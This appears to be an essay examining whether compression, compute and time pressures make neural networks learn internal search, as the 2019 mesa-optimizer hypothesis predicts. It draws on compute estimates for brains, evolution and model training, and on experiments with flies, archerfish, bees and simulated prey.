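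Some evidence suggests that genes supply parts of what search needs. Young rats form a map of their surroundings in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest. The ability to make the map is innate, but the rats learn its contents. Searching for a route requires this kind of map, although an animal could also use one just to recognise where it is.

The toy model from the formal arguments gives another reason for doubt. In this case P, the number of bits the base optimizer can use, represents the useful capacity of the genome. With the earlier figures of 10 bits for each bit of search and another 500 to get started, search does better than stored responses above 20 situations when P is 1,000. The threshold rises to 60 situations when P is 600, and search is impossible when P is 500 or less. Less genome capacity can therefore work against search if the search machinery takes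 many bits to specify. The model assumes that stored responses can't be compressed, which if anything biases it toward search.

The funnel argument is still a good reason to expect that brains don't rely on long inherited lists of unrelated responses, but it is a much weaker reason to expect search in particular.

### Parameter count is not description length

Ordinary training has no such bottleneck, but Hubinger and colleagues noted that one could appear if an outer process had to design networks for many different problems, because it would need a single compact method for designing all of them. The genomic networks described above were deliberately built with this kind of bottleneck.

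A network's parameter count reflects how much space its weights occupy, but the function they compute might have a much shorter description, so the count is not a reliable equivalent of genome size. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 1.6 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much as the human genome. With the same number of parameters, a network can memorise its training data, which uses a large share of its weights, or find a general rule that uses few of them.

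Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, describe a way to measure the difference. They ask how precisely one has to specify the weights to keep the network's error within some tolerance. To leading order, the number of bits is

λ × log<sub>2</sub>(1/tolerance)

where λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from their trained values. For a model in which every parameter matters separately, λ is half the number of parameters. With two parameters and a tolerance of 1/256, that comes to 8 bits. If one of the two has no effect on the output, λ falls to ½ and the model needs only 4 bits, although it still has two parameters.

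The researchers tested this on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the model's error rose by a fixed amount. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ. Both increased during training, so the models became harder to compress while their parameter counts stayed the same. Estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings, and Urdshals and colleagues expect them to differ from the true values, but the rounding test doesn't depend on these estimates.

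### How strongly does training favour simple functions?

A network with spare parameters can still be under description-length pressure if training prefers simple functions. One common source is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result about looped networks, which run the same layers repeatedly for as long as they need. If the shortest program for a function is K bits long, the smallest total size of the weights that compute it approaches

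K / log<sub>2</sub> K

in units of the smallest allowed weight, as K grows. A function with a million-bit program would need a total of roughly 50,000. The running time of the program doesn't appear in the formula. This is close to pure description-length pressure, the condition under which the 2019 hypothesis most strongly predicts mesa-optimizers.

The result is different for networks that run through their layers only once. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. In these networks, a measure of the size of the weights only roughly tracks the number of logic gates needed to compute the function, so minimising it might give a circuit with as many gates as the square of the smallest possible number. Each step of a computation needs gates, so a short program that runs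 for a long time, such as brute-force search, counts as complex.

Whether a preference for small weights helps search may therefore depend on whether the network can loop. Musat notes that writing intermediate tokens is a form of looping. By this reasoning, simplicity pressure should favour search more in a model that writes reasoning tokens than in one that answers in a single forward pass. However, both proofs concern the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find.

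Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, looked at what trained networks actually do. Their networks had to say whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, its shape was a better one, and in some versions a watermark gave extra information to a network that memorised many patterns. The theory is that a network picks the clue with the smallest total of

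bits to describe the model + number of examples × extra bits per example

where the second part is the price of imperfect predictions. Suppose colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 (invented figures). Colour has the smaller total up to 2,250 examples, and shape after that. The networks did switch from simpler to more complex clues as the researchers gave them more data, in the order the theory predicted.

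If large language models follow the same rule, which is a big extrapolation from coloured digits, they are under only weak pressure to find solutions with short descriptions. Over DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, a solution that takes a billion extra bits to describe would be favoured if it improved predictions by an average of just 0.00003 bits per token. With that much data, the pressure would not stop a network from storing many responses, provided they are useful often enough.

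Classical theory proves that choosing from a simple class of models leads to good predictions on new data. Newer accounts hold that training picks a simple individual model, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of this field, cautions that they have no matching proof. So even good evidence that training favours simple functions wouldn't show that this is why networks generalise, or that the simple function is a searcher.

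### Two pressures and one outcome

If the 2019 hypothesis is right, evolution combined a limit on description length, which favours search, with limits on time and energy, which work against it. The toy model shows why human planning can't tell us how strong either was. Let k be the number of bits the base optimizer needs to produce each bit of search, and let c again be the running cost of each bit. Search pays only if

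N > k / (1 − c)

where N is the number of situations that need different policies. Suppose human ancestors faced 50 such situations. If search is very compact, with k = 2, they would have evolved to search at any running cost below 0.96, which is severe speed pressure. If k = 40, the running cost must have been below 0.2. The fact that people plan fits both cases, and a larger N would allow still higher costs. We have one observation and three unknown quantities.

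The energy measurements suggest that energy added little to c, but they don't measure lost time or give any information about k. Comparing species doesn't easily separate the pressures either, because an animal with a larger brain usually has a tighter genomic bottleneck but also more neurons to search with, and often a longer life in which to meet new situations. Neural networks allow a cleaner comparison because a developer can change the penalty on reasoning tokens and the weight decay independently.

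## Compute estimates: evolution, lifetime learning and pretraining

The energy and time a system uses can only affect whether it searches if the process that selects the system responds to them. Natural selection does, because an animal that wastes energy or time tends to leave fewer offspring. It is less clear whether neural network training does, partly because people disagree about which biological process training resembles.

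### Three ways to match training with biology

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to what a person learns in life. The usual comparison between training and human learning has several mismatches. Pretraining uses the text of the whole internet, stops before anyone uses the model, and sometimes wipes out one skill while adding another, whereas people learn from a handful of examples, never stop learning and forget gradually. These mismatches disappear if training is compared to evolution, which is also slow, needs a huge amount of experience, comes before lifetime learning and can lose old abilities.

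Evolution and pretraining are also linked mathematically, because under certain assumptions the expected change in an inherited trait follows the gradient of fitness. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* derives a version of this from mutation and selection, in which a single lineage behaves like noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. But the two processes improve very different things, since fitness depends partly on how much energy a brain uses, while pretraining reduces only prediction error.

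Another problem, which Buckman raises, is that language models have more parameters than the human genome has base pairs, and a model starts a conversation knowing far more than a newborn. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* proposed almost the same match, but its author withdrew most of it after a reply on this point. The reply assumed that a synapse holds about as much information as a parameter. Since the genome is far too small to specify every synapse, roughly 99.9% of what people know would have to come from their own experience. A network's weights would then correspond to learned synapses, and the closest thing to a genome would be the few kilobytes of code that define the network.

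The author's main remaining objection was that a short program can expand into a much longer one, so many synapses may be redundant. The genomic-bottleneck experiments partly support this.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes matches evolution with engineers, the genome with code, within-lifetime learning with training, and an adult's behaviour with the trained network. His best argument is about compute. An automated search has to run its candidates a great many times, so it suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in pictures. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and a search over them would have to repeat those weeks for every candidate. In practice, people invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves.

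Byrnes's example was a network that learns to play Pac-Man. He didn't think that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned as people do. Someone working on a hard question learns things early that change how they think later, whereas GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it answers. Newer models can write down what they have worked out and build on it, but their weights normally stay fixed too.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison with evolution because evolution works at two very unequal levels, learning within a lifetime and selection across generations. Assuming a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection then makes one small change to the genome, and everything the brain learned is lost unless culture passes it on. Nobody trains neural networks this way. Pope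 describes a method that used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner learning loop, and later work that performed about as well without almost all of that compute.

Reasoning models have brought back a mild version of this imbalance. A model that writes 10,000 tokens between weight updates takes 10,000 steps per update, about 100,000 times fewer than Pope's figure for a brain. Pope considers within-lifetime learning more informative about AI than evolution is, but he calls that "a stupidly low bar" and doesn't find either very informative.

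Amodei places pretraining between evolution and human learning, and he argued in the interview with Patel that training needn't match any one process. He described a scale that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reactions. He put reinforcement learning in the same place as pretraining, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel said it was odd that companies build special training environments to teach models particular office tools if models learn so well from their prompts. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to produce general ability, as varied text did in pretraining, rather than to cover every skill.

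The claim that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and lifetime learning is hard to refute, because one can explain any mismatch by placing pretraining closer to one or the other. Numerical estimates make the claim more informative.

### How Cotra counted

The best-known attempt to express all this in FLOPs is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much training compute a "transformative" AI would need, meaning an AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020 and are now mostly of historical interest as forecasts, but the counts behind them are still useful.

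Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second. For comparison, a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and signals arrive at each of them between once every ten seconds and twice a second. The lifetime estimate covers the first 32 years of life, which is about a billion seconds. Multiplying the two gives

10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs

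A summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI gives a starting figure of 10<sup>27</sup> and a final median of 10<sup>28</sup>. The starting figure must already include an upward adjustment of about a thousandfold. The report went higher still partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure would have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used enough compute for transformative AI.

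For evolution, Cotra estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOPs in total. She assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time, each computing as much on average as a nematode worm. If neurons are between 600 million and a billion years old, each animal performed roughly 3,000 to 5,000 FLOPs per second on average, which seems reasonable for a worm with 302 neurons and several thousand synapses.

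Most of the 10<sup>41</sup> comes from the number of animals. A single unbroken line of worms would have performed only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs in all that time, about as many as a human brain performs in 28 hours. The animals used this computation to find food, avoid predators and learn, while natural selection acted only on which of them survived and reproduced. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information selection received. It also leaves out the environment, which a developer would have to simulate to repeat evolution in a computer.

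Cotra's genome estimate is a hybrid. It gives the model as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 775 million, and allows it 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs for each second's worth of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. It also assumes that feedback is as sparse as in evolution, with each data point covering several years. The general formula is

training compute = FLOPs per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

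The genome estimate has a median of about 10<sup>33</sup> FLOPs. Dividing by 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPs per second gives 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, or around 3 billion years of experience. If each data point covers four years, that is about 800 million data points, roughly one per parameter.

Cotra gave the evolution and genome estimates a weight of 10% each and the lifetime estimate 5%. She gave 65% in total to three estimates based on scaling up ordinary neural networks, with midpoints from 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup> FLOPs. She reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of these estimates were too low.

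### Where current training falls

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published data on how the company's models had improved (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to train, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026) adds that this includes the reinforcement learning after pretraining, and that many models used considerably less. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

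| What the figure counts | FLOPs | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for 32 years, without adjustments | 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 times less |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, initial training run | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 times less |
| Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Equal |
| Cotra's lifetime estimate | 10<sup>28</sup> | 100 times more |
| Cotra's genome estimate | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10 million times more |
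| Cotra's evolution estimate | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> times more |

In compute, training is much closer to lifetime learning than to evolution. Even a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOPs wouldn't change this. The comparison also suggests that Cotra's low-end estimates deserved more weight than they got, although her lifetime estimate assumed older, less efficient algorithms.

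This supports Byrnes and Pope only modestly, because processes that use similar amounts of compute can work very differently. The 10<sup>26</sup> also leaves out the work of designing the training. Kaplan attributes the efficiency of recent models to rapid algorithmic progress, which comes from people improving the code. Byrnes matches that code with the genome. Pope doubted in 2023 that OpenAI had used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final training run. By Cotra's figures, the evolution behind a human brain involved 10<sup>17</sup> times as much computation as the brain's first 32 years.

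A single figure for training compute also combines pretraining and reinforcement learning, which respond differently to running costs. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems or write code. In an example from Radar Digital, models' capability scores did not follow their pretraining results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

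### Words heard and tokens read

The comparison looks different for data than for compute. Grimmer assumes that a person takes in 20,000 words a day. At that rate, a child hears 7.3 million words a year and reaches 100 million at nearly 14. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as people learn from, sets its limit at the same 100 million words. At three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text comes to roughly 25 trillion words, about what 250,000 such children would together hear by that age.

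Grimmer thinks we should also count the language that shaped our inherited ability to learn it. Over 100,000 years, a single line of parents and children would have taken in

20,000 × 365 × 100,000 = 730 billion words

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Grimmer finds it a remarkable coincidence that language models began to succeed when they reached this scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has since been trained on 34 times as many words as the whole lineage heard.

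Hardly any of those 730 billion words can have left a trace in the genome. Its full capacity is 6.2 billion bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per word even if it stored nothing else. Selection also acts on whether people survive and have children, not on each word they misunderstand. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, at 8 bits each, can hold about 0.4 bits per training token, and training uses the error on every token. The model has therefore had far more opportunity than the lineage to store language, although both were exposed to comparable amounts.

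The figures for compute and data are consistent once we compare computation per word. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second, a brain performs about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs for each of its 20,000 daily words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training used about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> per word, around 10,000 times less. The brain also handles vision, movement and balance, so it doesn't devote all that computation to language. But what children see and do also helps them learn what words mean. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* came to treat this as a strong objection to the original argument.

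A network trained on trillions of words encounters common situations thousands of times, so storing a response to each can be worthwhile. A child sees far fewer examples and often has to work out what to do in a new situation. People may therefore search for a response because examples are scarce, even if saving energy would favor stored ones. This makes human planning a weaker guide to what a network would do under the same energy constraints.

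The danger of learning by trial and error could have the same effect. In Grimmer's model of childhood, every failed task carries some risk of death. The logarithm of a child's chance of surviving to adulthood is then a sum over all the steps of learning:

log F = L(θ<sub>1</sub>) + L(θ<sub>2</sub>) + … + L(θ<sub>N</sub>)

where L(θ<sub>n</sub>) is the logarithm of the chance of surviving step n with the abilities the child has by then. Performance early in life counts as much as performance at the end.

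In an example with invented figures, a young animal faces 1,000 risky tasks before adulthood. An animal with decent instincts has a 0.01% chance of dying on each task, so it has a 90% chance of reaching adulthood. A slow learner has a 1% chance of dying on each of the first 100 tasks and a 0.001% chance on each of the rest. Its risk on the later tasks is a tenth of the instinctive animal's, but only 36% of slow learners reach adulthood. A developer who keeps the final network and discards the earlier versions would choose the slow learner.

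This pressure favours instincts and fast learning, and probably search too, since an animal that can predict a fatal move doesn't have to try it. Ordinary pretraining has no similar pressure, because a wrong prediction early in training uses the same compute as a right one and does no lasting harm.

### Which selection process responds to a running cost?

Natural selection acts on whole animals. If two mice make equally good decisions but one takes half a second longer each time, a cat is more likely to catch the slower one, and its descendants will become rarer. The running cost c in the toy model represents this kind of loss. Evolution has also produced mechanisms that respond to costs within an animal's lifetime, such as the fall in leptin that makes a hungry male mouse's vision less precise.

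Pretraining scores a network only on how well it predicts the next token. The number of FLOPs in an ordinary forward pass doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it doesn't affect how gradient descent adjusts them.

Adding a price for compute to the score would make no difference. The total would be

prediction error + c × FLOPs per token

and the second term is the same for every setting of the weights. Its gradient is zero, so training would proceed exactly as before, even with a very high c. In an animal the corresponding term depends on how the brain works, so selection can reduce it.

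Gradient descent therefore works within a limit on computation, with no penalty for computation below that limit. A network with 60 layers can take at most 60 sequential steps, and it gains nothing by finishing in 30. The limit still has an indirect effect, which Vendrov described: search displaces other useful processing. However, this effect shrinks when the network has spare capacity, while an animal that deliberates for longer loses time however many neurons it has.

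Reinforcement learning on written reasoning is different, because the weights influence how many tokens the model produces. Unless the developer sets a token limit or an explicit length penalty, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens scores as well as one after 100. Either measure makes the score depend on how much the model writes, and a token limit works like the deadlines in the formal arguments.

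Developers, however, pay for every token, because they buy the chips and electricity and lose customers if answers take too long. Byrnes's match works better than Buckman's here, because engineers and evolution both respond to the resources used in running a network or brain, and gradient descent doesn't. But developers mostly choose the network's size, its design and how long to train it. Gradient descent then determines whether the network learns to search or to store responses. Natural selection can change both how large a brain grows and how it tends to use its neurons. So evolution could make an animal deliberate less without shrinking its brain, whereas a developer who makes the forward pass cheaper has only made the network smaller.

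### How expected use affects a model's size

A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to choose a smaller network and train it for longer. By the usual rules of thumb, a model with N active parameters, trained on D tokens, that later processes T tokens for its users needs

6ND + 2NT

FLOPs in total. A smaller N reduces both terms, but the model then needs more training tokens to perform as well.

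Suppose that a model's avoidable error has two parts. One falls by about a fifth each time the number of parameters doubles, and the other falls by about a fifth each time the number of training tokens doubles. These figures are simplified, but real networks show similar diminishing returns. Suppose also that the two parts are equal for a network with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which means that it reaches its level of performance with the least training compute.

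Halving the parameters raises the part of the error that depends on parameter count by 26%. Offsetting this takes about 2.5 times as many training tokens, which raises training compute by 23% but halves the compute per token in use. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.8 trillion tokens in use. Halving the parameters again would require 14 times the original training data to match the original performance.

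| Tokens processed in use | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens | 50 billion parameters, 4.9 trillion training tokens | 25 billion parameters, 28 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10 trillion | 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 100 trillion | 21.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

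All three networks perform equally well, but the best choice depends on demand. With these figures, no amount of extra data can make up for having fewer than 12.5 billion parameters.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 for the largest network in the example. Much of the difference may come from its mixture-of-experts design, which also stores knowledge in parameters that are inactive at any given moment. Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, guesses that the most compute-efficient ratio for training a less sparse mixture is about 60. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining some of their existing models, which would take later versions past the point that is most efficient for training alone.

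A similar tradeoff applies in evolution, because neurons use energy throughout an animal's life. A species could in principle manage with a smaller brain and a longer period of learning, but a long childhood is dangerous in Grimmer's model and delays reproduction. For a developer, the main downsides of longer training are the extra compute and a later release.

Training a smaller network for longer could make search more or less likely. A smaller network usually has fewer or narrower layers, which leaves less room for search within a forward pass, and longer training may also favour heuristics, as Hubinger and colleagues expected. But the network also has less room to store responses and more data to account for. In the example, halving the parameters raises the training tokens per parameter from 20 to about 99. This makes compact general methods more valuable, and search may be one of them.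 The developer can also spend some of the savings on reasoning tokens, as users of DeepSeek-V4-Flash do when they give it a larger budget to match the Pro version. A high running cost would then move search out of the forward pass and into the written reasoning.

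## Reaction-time studies of predators, prey and foragers

The energy measurements suggest that thinking uses little extra energy, but they don't show how much an animal loses by taking time to think. That loss depends on the situation. A mouse alone in its nest can deliberate for a minute and lose nothing, but a delay of half a second may be fatal if a cat is nearby. In a few experiments, researchers have measured the loss from a delay by counting the flies a predator ate or the food that competitors got to first.

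### Eight milliseconds in a fly's take-off

A fruit fly can take off in two ways when it sees something rushing towards it. In the slower one, it raises its wings fully before it jumps, which makes its flight stable. In the faster one, it skips this step and often tumbles through the air. Catherine von Reyn, Gwyneth Card and colleagues filmed more than 4,000 flies while a dark circle expanded on a dome around them, imitating an attack by a damselfly, which preys on fruit flies. The fast take-off was 8 milliseconds quicker on average, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which runs their laboratory (HHMI, 2014).

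Two unusually thick neurons, the giant fibres, trigger the fast take-off. Flies whose giant fibres were silenced still escaped, but used only the slow take-off. Von Reyn and Card propose that an approaching object first sets off the slow take-off, and that the giant fibres interrupt it if the object gets close enough. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* adds that flies choose the fast take-off more often when the object approaches faster. Two stored responses and a threshold are enough to explain these results, without any search.

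In *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation*, Chai, Morrow and colleagues (2025) tested whether 8 milliseconds matter to a fly's survival. They put 100 flies with silenced giant fibres and 100 with working ones in a box with ten wild-caught damselflies for eight hours. They told the groups apart by clipping the left or right wing tip, and checked separately that the choice of side made no difference. The damselflies ate more of the silenced flies. In films of 31 attacks, silenced flies escaped half as often as the others. The sample was small, but every fly with working giant fibres escaped the attacks that peaked below 0.167 metres per second, and many silenced flies did not.

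The silenced flies began their take-off no later than the others but took longer to leave the ground, so the experiment measures the harm from slow action, not from slow thinking. An equal delay from slow thinking would presumably help a predator just as much. Damselflies caught all but one of the silenced flies they came within about 3 millimetres of. At 0.167 metres per second, a damselfly covers 1.3 millimetres, nearly half that distance, during the 8-millisecond delay.

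A single attack sets a hard deadline for the fly to leave the ground, but attacks differ in speed. Suppose the time available were spread evenly between 10 and 50 milliseconds (invented figures). Within that range, each extra millisecond the fly took to react would lose it another 2.5% of its encounters, so 8 extra milliseconds would lose it 20%. Natural selection acts on the average over many attacks, so a series of hard deadlines can have the same effect as a penalty that rises steeply and linearly with reaction time.

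### Fast decisions in archerfish and dragonflies

Archerfish shoot insects off leaves with a jet of water and then have to reach them before other fish do. In the wild, surface-feeding halfbeaks outnumber archerfish by at least ten to one, so a halfbeak is usually closer to the landing point. *The archerfish predictive C-start* (Schuster, 2023) reviews field experiments in which researchers dropped food from a platform and the archerfish got about 98% of it. They watch the first moments of the fall, turn towards where the food will land and set off at the speed that will get them there just in time. The turns are accurate to about 6 degrees.

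Schuster says the fish can start within 40 milliseconds of the first movement. One reviewer of *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* saw little support for that figure, but the decision clearly takes less than a tenth of a second.

The fish make fast starts only when they have a reason to hurry. When researchers moved each fish to its own tank, it kept shooting down insects but eventually stopped making fast starts. The fast starts returned once the fish were together again.

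Archerfish don't decide more accurately when they take longer, although more time usually makes decisions more accurate. *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* (Krause, Schulze and Schuster, 2025) found that response time explained at most about half a per cent of the variation in the fish's errors. *Small circuits for large tasks* (Schlegel and Schuster, 2008) attributed the decision to surprisingly small circuitry and showed that the fish do just as well when they can't see the insect beforehand or tell when it will start to move. The fish get all the information they need in the first moments of the insect's fall, so waiting wouldn't help them.

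An archerfish could choose its turn from a stored table or from a far more compact rule for how things fall. The table would be enormous, because it would need an entry for every combination of the insect's speed, direction and height with the fish's own position. Krause and colleagues tested this by showing archerfish a moving disc on a screen and changing the rule. The disc veered off by about 40 degrees after the fish would normally have decided, and food appeared at the new landing point. The fish learned to aim at the new points even when they saw only the straight part of the path, though this took 55 days of experiments and more than 1,750 presentations. Their response time didn't change. They had trained at a single height but aimed correctly at new heights from the first attempts, which they could not have done by overwriting entries in a table.

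The archerfish seems to calculate its turn directly, as Gaussian elimination does in the debate over Demski's argument. These experiments provide no evidence that it generates several possible turns and compares them. The fish may be an example of a time penalty favouring direct calculation. It also retrains slowly and then uses what it has learned quickly, which resembles a network that learns a rule over many updates and then applies it in one forward pass.

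Other fast hunters rely on prediction too. Perching dragonflies catch 83% to 97% of the prey they go after by flying to where the prey will be (*Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*). Mischiati and colleagues concluded in 2015 that this pursuit relies on predictions from an internal model of the target (cited in *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior*). Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017) found that dragonfly neurons that respond to small targets have heightened sensitivity just ahead of the target's path and suppression around it (*A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*). The effect continued to spread forward when the target disappeared behind something.

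Search requires a prediction for each candidate action and a way to choose between them. These neurons provide part of this by predicting where one target is going. The steering may be quite simple, since the dragonfly seems to align its body with the prey's direction of flight and keep the prey within a cone of about 50 degrees overhead.

### When hasty bees gather more

Bees choosing between flowers can lose time by deciding slowly or waste a visit by choosing wrongly. Lars Chittka, Adrian Dyer and colleagues (2003) had bumblebees choose between similarly coloured flowers in a projected virtual meadow. Some bees were consistently quick and careless, and others were slow and accurate. Fresh Science's *What can bees teach us about speed shopping?* reports that individual bees slowed down and made fewer mistakes when the wrong flowers held bitter quinine. *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal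 decision making* (Chittka, Skorupski and Raine, 2009) adds that the tradeoff appears only when the colours are hard to tell apart.

Later results fit the tradeoff between speed and accuracy less neatly. In *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning*, bumblebees inspected flowers for equally long whether the wrong ones held water or quinine. In another experiment, honeybees took an average of 0.6 seconds over correct choices and 1.2 seconds over incorrect ones, according to The Conversation's *Bees are astonishingly good at making decisions*. This needn't contradict the tradeoff, because some flowers were probably harder to judge, which would both slow the bees down and lead to more mistakes. MaBouDi's *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* describes tests that used blended colours to make the evidence ambiguous.

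Chittka and colleagues argue that a fast, error-prone bee can do better when mistakes cost little. Suppose a hasty bee decides in half a second and is right 80% of the time, while a careful bee takes 2 seconds and is right 95% of the time. Flying to a flower and feeding takes another 3 seconds, and the right flower gives one unit of nectar (all invented figures). The rates are

hasty: 0.80 / 3.5 = 0.23 units per second

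careful: 0.95 / 5 = 0.19 units per second

so the hasty bee gathers 20% more. If each mistake also costs the equivalent of one unit of nectar, the rates fall to 0.17 and 0.18, and the careful bee comes out slightly ahead. Real bees show a similar pattern in *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics*. Faster bees collected more nectar when there were no predators about, and more accurate bees did better under threat.

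Vision is noisy, and a longer look lets a bee average out the noise until it has enough evidence to accept or reject the flower. The bees' extra time therefore isn't evidence of search.

### Simulated prey that plan ahead

The clearest test of search against a predator is the set of simulations in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020). The simulated prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, at least 14 moves away, while a predator averaging 1.5 times its speed hunted it. The predator chased the prey on 75% of its moves and moved at random on the rest.

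Planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator. Before each move, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves, concentrating on the promising ones. The researchers set the number of simulated states per move at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. Habit-driven prey picked a route that had previously brought a planner to safety and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

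| Surroundings | Benefit of simulating more states | Planning (5,000 states) compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Open, prey sees only a short way | Smaller | No significant difference |
| Open, prey sees further | Larger | No significant difference |
| Light clutter | Smaller | No significant difference |
| Medium clutter | Largest | Planning survives more often |
| Heavy clutter | Smaller | No significant difference |

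In open surroundings, nearly all the successful routes followed the edges, so replaying one worked as well as planning. Heavy clutter also left few routes to choose from. Medium clutter produced a patchwork of open and closed ground, which Mugan and MacIver compare to savanna. There the prey could hide and double back, and the best move depended on what the predator had just done. Eyesight also mattered in this terrain, since planners that could see at most five cells ahead survived no more often than habit-driven prey with unrestricted sight.

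Mugan and MacIver also tested prey that followed habits in poorly connected places and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones. These prey survived about as often as prey that planned before every move.

These results overstate the advantage of search, because the habit-driven prey use a weak stored policy. If they can see the predator at the start, they choose among routes that worked against a predator in that position, but they ignore every move it makes afterwards. The advantage in medium clutter therefore comes partly from search and partly from just reacting to the predator's moves. A better stored policy could also react to each move without simulating anything, by listing a move for every combination of the two animals' positions. That is 225 × 225, or about 50,000 entries, which would take up only 13 kilobytes at 2 bits per move. The list would have to be much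 longer to account for where the predator was last seen when it is out of sight, and each new landscape would need its own list.

The model also ignores the time that planning takes. It limits the number of states a planner can simulate, but the predator in effect stands still while the prey deliberates. In the terms of the toy model, c is zero. If an animal could simulate one state every 5 milliseconds, simulating 5,000 states in sequence would take 25 seconds per move.

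Mugan and MacIver argue that land animals have more time to plan. Vertebrates could see about 100 times further after they left the water, so where a fish has around a second to decide, the same animal on land has at least 100 times as long. *A short natural history of mental time travels* also argues that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range. But the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of moves planned ahead. With four possible moves at each step, having 100 times as long lets a full search look only 3.3 moves further ahead. Searching 5,000 states covers about six moves, and covering all 14 would take 268 million. Extra time helps much more if the animal can ignore most of the branches. Experiments on people can measure planning in real time, which these simulations do not.

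### A hundred steps in half a second

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons need a few milliseconds for each step. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* concludes that the brain does such tasks in about 100 steps in sequence, an argument that Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made in 1982. At 5 milliseconds per step,

500 ms / 5 ms = 100 steps

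By the same calculation, an archerfish that starts moving after 40 to 100 milliseconds has time for 8 to 20 steps, including those its eyes take to respond. The fly's 8 milliseconds allow one or two. These are too few steps for any animal to imagine a long sequence of moves.

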